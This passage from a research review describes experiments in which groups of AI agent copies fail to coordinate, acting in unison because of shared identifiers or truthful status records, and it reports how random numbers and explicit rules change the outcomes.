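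The exact effect of adding agents is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers filled groups that needed more people first, so each group's makeup was related to when people arrived. They also recruited everyone within a few days. Their main test gives p = 0.004 for the rise in imbalance, but this assumes the eight sets of groups are independent. Combining sets that were meant to share a recruitment session leaves four units and raises p to 0.06, the lowest value possible with four.

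### One identifier or four

Copies lack people's differing habits, but software often makes them differ by accident when it gives them *identifiers*, long strings of letters and digits that label agents or records. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that some models use these strings to make choices without being told to.

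The researchers formed groups of four copies and asked each copy whether to participate in a task. The group's loss was (*f* − ⅓)², where *f* is the share of copies that participated. The loss is lowest, about 0.007, when exactly one copy participates, and it averages 0.056 when each copy independently participates with probability ⅓. The copies could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention random choice.

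An agent can read its identifier as a number. When tested alone, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly participated if that number fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This works well if each copy has its own random identifier, because the identifiers then act as separate draws. Groups of both models had losses of around 0.05 with such identifiers.

When all four copies saw the same identifier, they participated about as often on average, but 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous. Independent choices would have made only about 20% unanimous. The losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. A group that always acts together, participating a third of the time, has an expected loss of

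⅓ × (1 − ⅓)² + ⅔ × (0 − ⅓)² ≈ 0.22.

Private information separates copies only if it differs in the part they use, so having different identifiers was not always enough. One common type of identifier starts with the time of its creation, so four created in the same millisecond begin with the same digits and differ only later. In 2026, the numbers they encode are about 1/157 of the maximum, well below ⅓. Nearly every copy therefore participated, and the losses rose to 0.385 and 0.368.

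Telling each copy to participate with probability ⅓, independently of the others, reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the copies shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. When each copy saw both a private identifier and a shared one, it mostly used the private one, and the loss stayed close to the level with private identifiers alone.

These rules are hard to predict in new settings. Before collecting data, the researchers wrote down 89 predictions, and 21 of them were wrong. For example, they expected Sol to treat the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as tiny numbers and always participate. Instead, agents 1 and 3 nearly always participated, agent 2 almost never did, and agent 4 did about a third of the time. GPT-6 Luna also used its identifier less consistently, and only 33% of its groups with a shared identifier were unanimous.

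### Nine jobs and two servers

Agents in the identifier experiment knew what share of the group should participate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* studies a setting where each agent wants only to finish its own job and has no such target. Sixteen agents send jobs to two servers before a deadline. Server A can process six jobs a round and server B two. If a server gets too many requests, a lottery decides which ones it accepts.

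When both servers worked normally, publishing the previous round's requests and results made the agents move together. In each of the 12 GPT-6 Luna groups, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten that A rejected all moved to server B, and the eight that still remained all moved back to A. Without the published counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main experiments, server A fails and then recovers, but the public status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable. Published counts can help here because a successful request shows that A is working again. In one comparison, groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

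To study how agents divide the work once they know about the recovery, the researchers had a program play the early rounds. This left nine agents with one job each and one last chance to submit it. If *m* agents choose A and the rest choose B, they complete

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

jobs. A planner who sends six or seven agents to A gets all eight possible completions. If all nine choose A, they complete six.

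If all agents choose A with the same probability, the best value is 0.741. They then complete 7.40 jobs on average, and complete all eight just over half the time. A request to A succeeds about 86% of the time and one to B about 71%, so selfish agents would choose A more often. In the symmetric equilibrium, they choose A with probability 0.811, which lowers the average to 7.29 jobs.

The researchers then gave the agents a truthful record showing that A had processed a job in the previous round. They tested five models, each with 24 groups and 216 choices in total.

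| Model | Jobs completed without the record | Jobs completed with the record | Choices of A with the record, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 215 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 216 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 216 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 212 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 69 |

With the record, four of the five models sent almost all their requests to A. Opus's only exceptions were four refusals to answer. Sol gained a lot, because without the record nearly all its copies had crowded onto the smaller server. The other three gained little or nothing. Luna's copies had split almost evenly when they were unsure about A, and the record ended that useful split. Gemini, the fifth model, sent most of its requests to B, and the researchers could not explain why.

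Everyone choosing A is not an equilibrium either. Each agent succeeds with probability 6/9, or 67%, while one that moved alone to B would be certain to succeed. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but telling them so in a separate test did not solve the problem. Haiku still always chose A, while Luna chose it more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

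The benefit of the record is harder to estimate than the crowding, because the models' behaviour varied between tests. In four tests in October 2026 with the same prompt, Luna chose A 27%, 51%, 41% and 52% of the time without the record, so the record's estimated effect on Luna ranged from a gain of 1.83 jobs to a loss of 0.25. The variation might come from chance or from the provider updating the model without changing its name. When Luna saw the record, however, it chose A at least 98% of the time in all four tests.

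### The same numbers, shared or separate

Giving each agent an unexplained random number between 0 and 1 raised Sol's average from 6.00 to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. The agents may have used the differences between their numbers, or simply having a number in the prompt may have changed how they chose.

The researchers generated 24 numbers and used each one nine times. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each agent in a group saw a different one. The two conditions therefore used the same 216 prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

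| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A about as often when groups shared a number (160 times) as when they did not (158 times), but its choices were distributed differently across groups. With a shared number, 17 of the 24 groups sent everyone to A and completed six jobs. The other seven sent most of their agents to B and completed an average of three. With different numbers, most groups used both servers.

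In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. This resembles how it used identifiers. The resulting split happened to be close to the best one for these servers, but there is no evidence that Sol worked out the right probability, and the researchers did not test whether it would adjust to servers with other capacities.

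The numbers had almost no effect on Luna and Haiku. Opus was not part of the grouping test, but it had refused to answer a third of the time when the researchers gave it private numbers. Random numbers therefore do not help every model, which may help explain why private numbers did so little in the minority-game pilot.

An explicit rule worked for more models. When the researchers told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Sol and Haiku followed the rule every time and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna completed 7.42. They fell short of the maximum of eight because the number of agents who drew a number below 0.22 varied from group to group.

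A rule that bound only some of the agents lowered Luna's average in one test and raised it in another. In the earlier test, agents with low numbers had to choose B, while the others could decide for themselves. More than half of Luna's agents that could decide also chose B, and its average fell from 6.25 jobs to 5.25. In the later test, the agents were also told how many of them remained, and the same rule raised Luna's average from 7.12 to 7.67.

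Crowding matters only if it leaves work undone. With six jobs remaining instead of nine, Haiku's agents all chose A and all succeeded. With nine jobs and one extra round, A processed six and then the other three. But when A could process only three jobs a round, the truthful record reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75.
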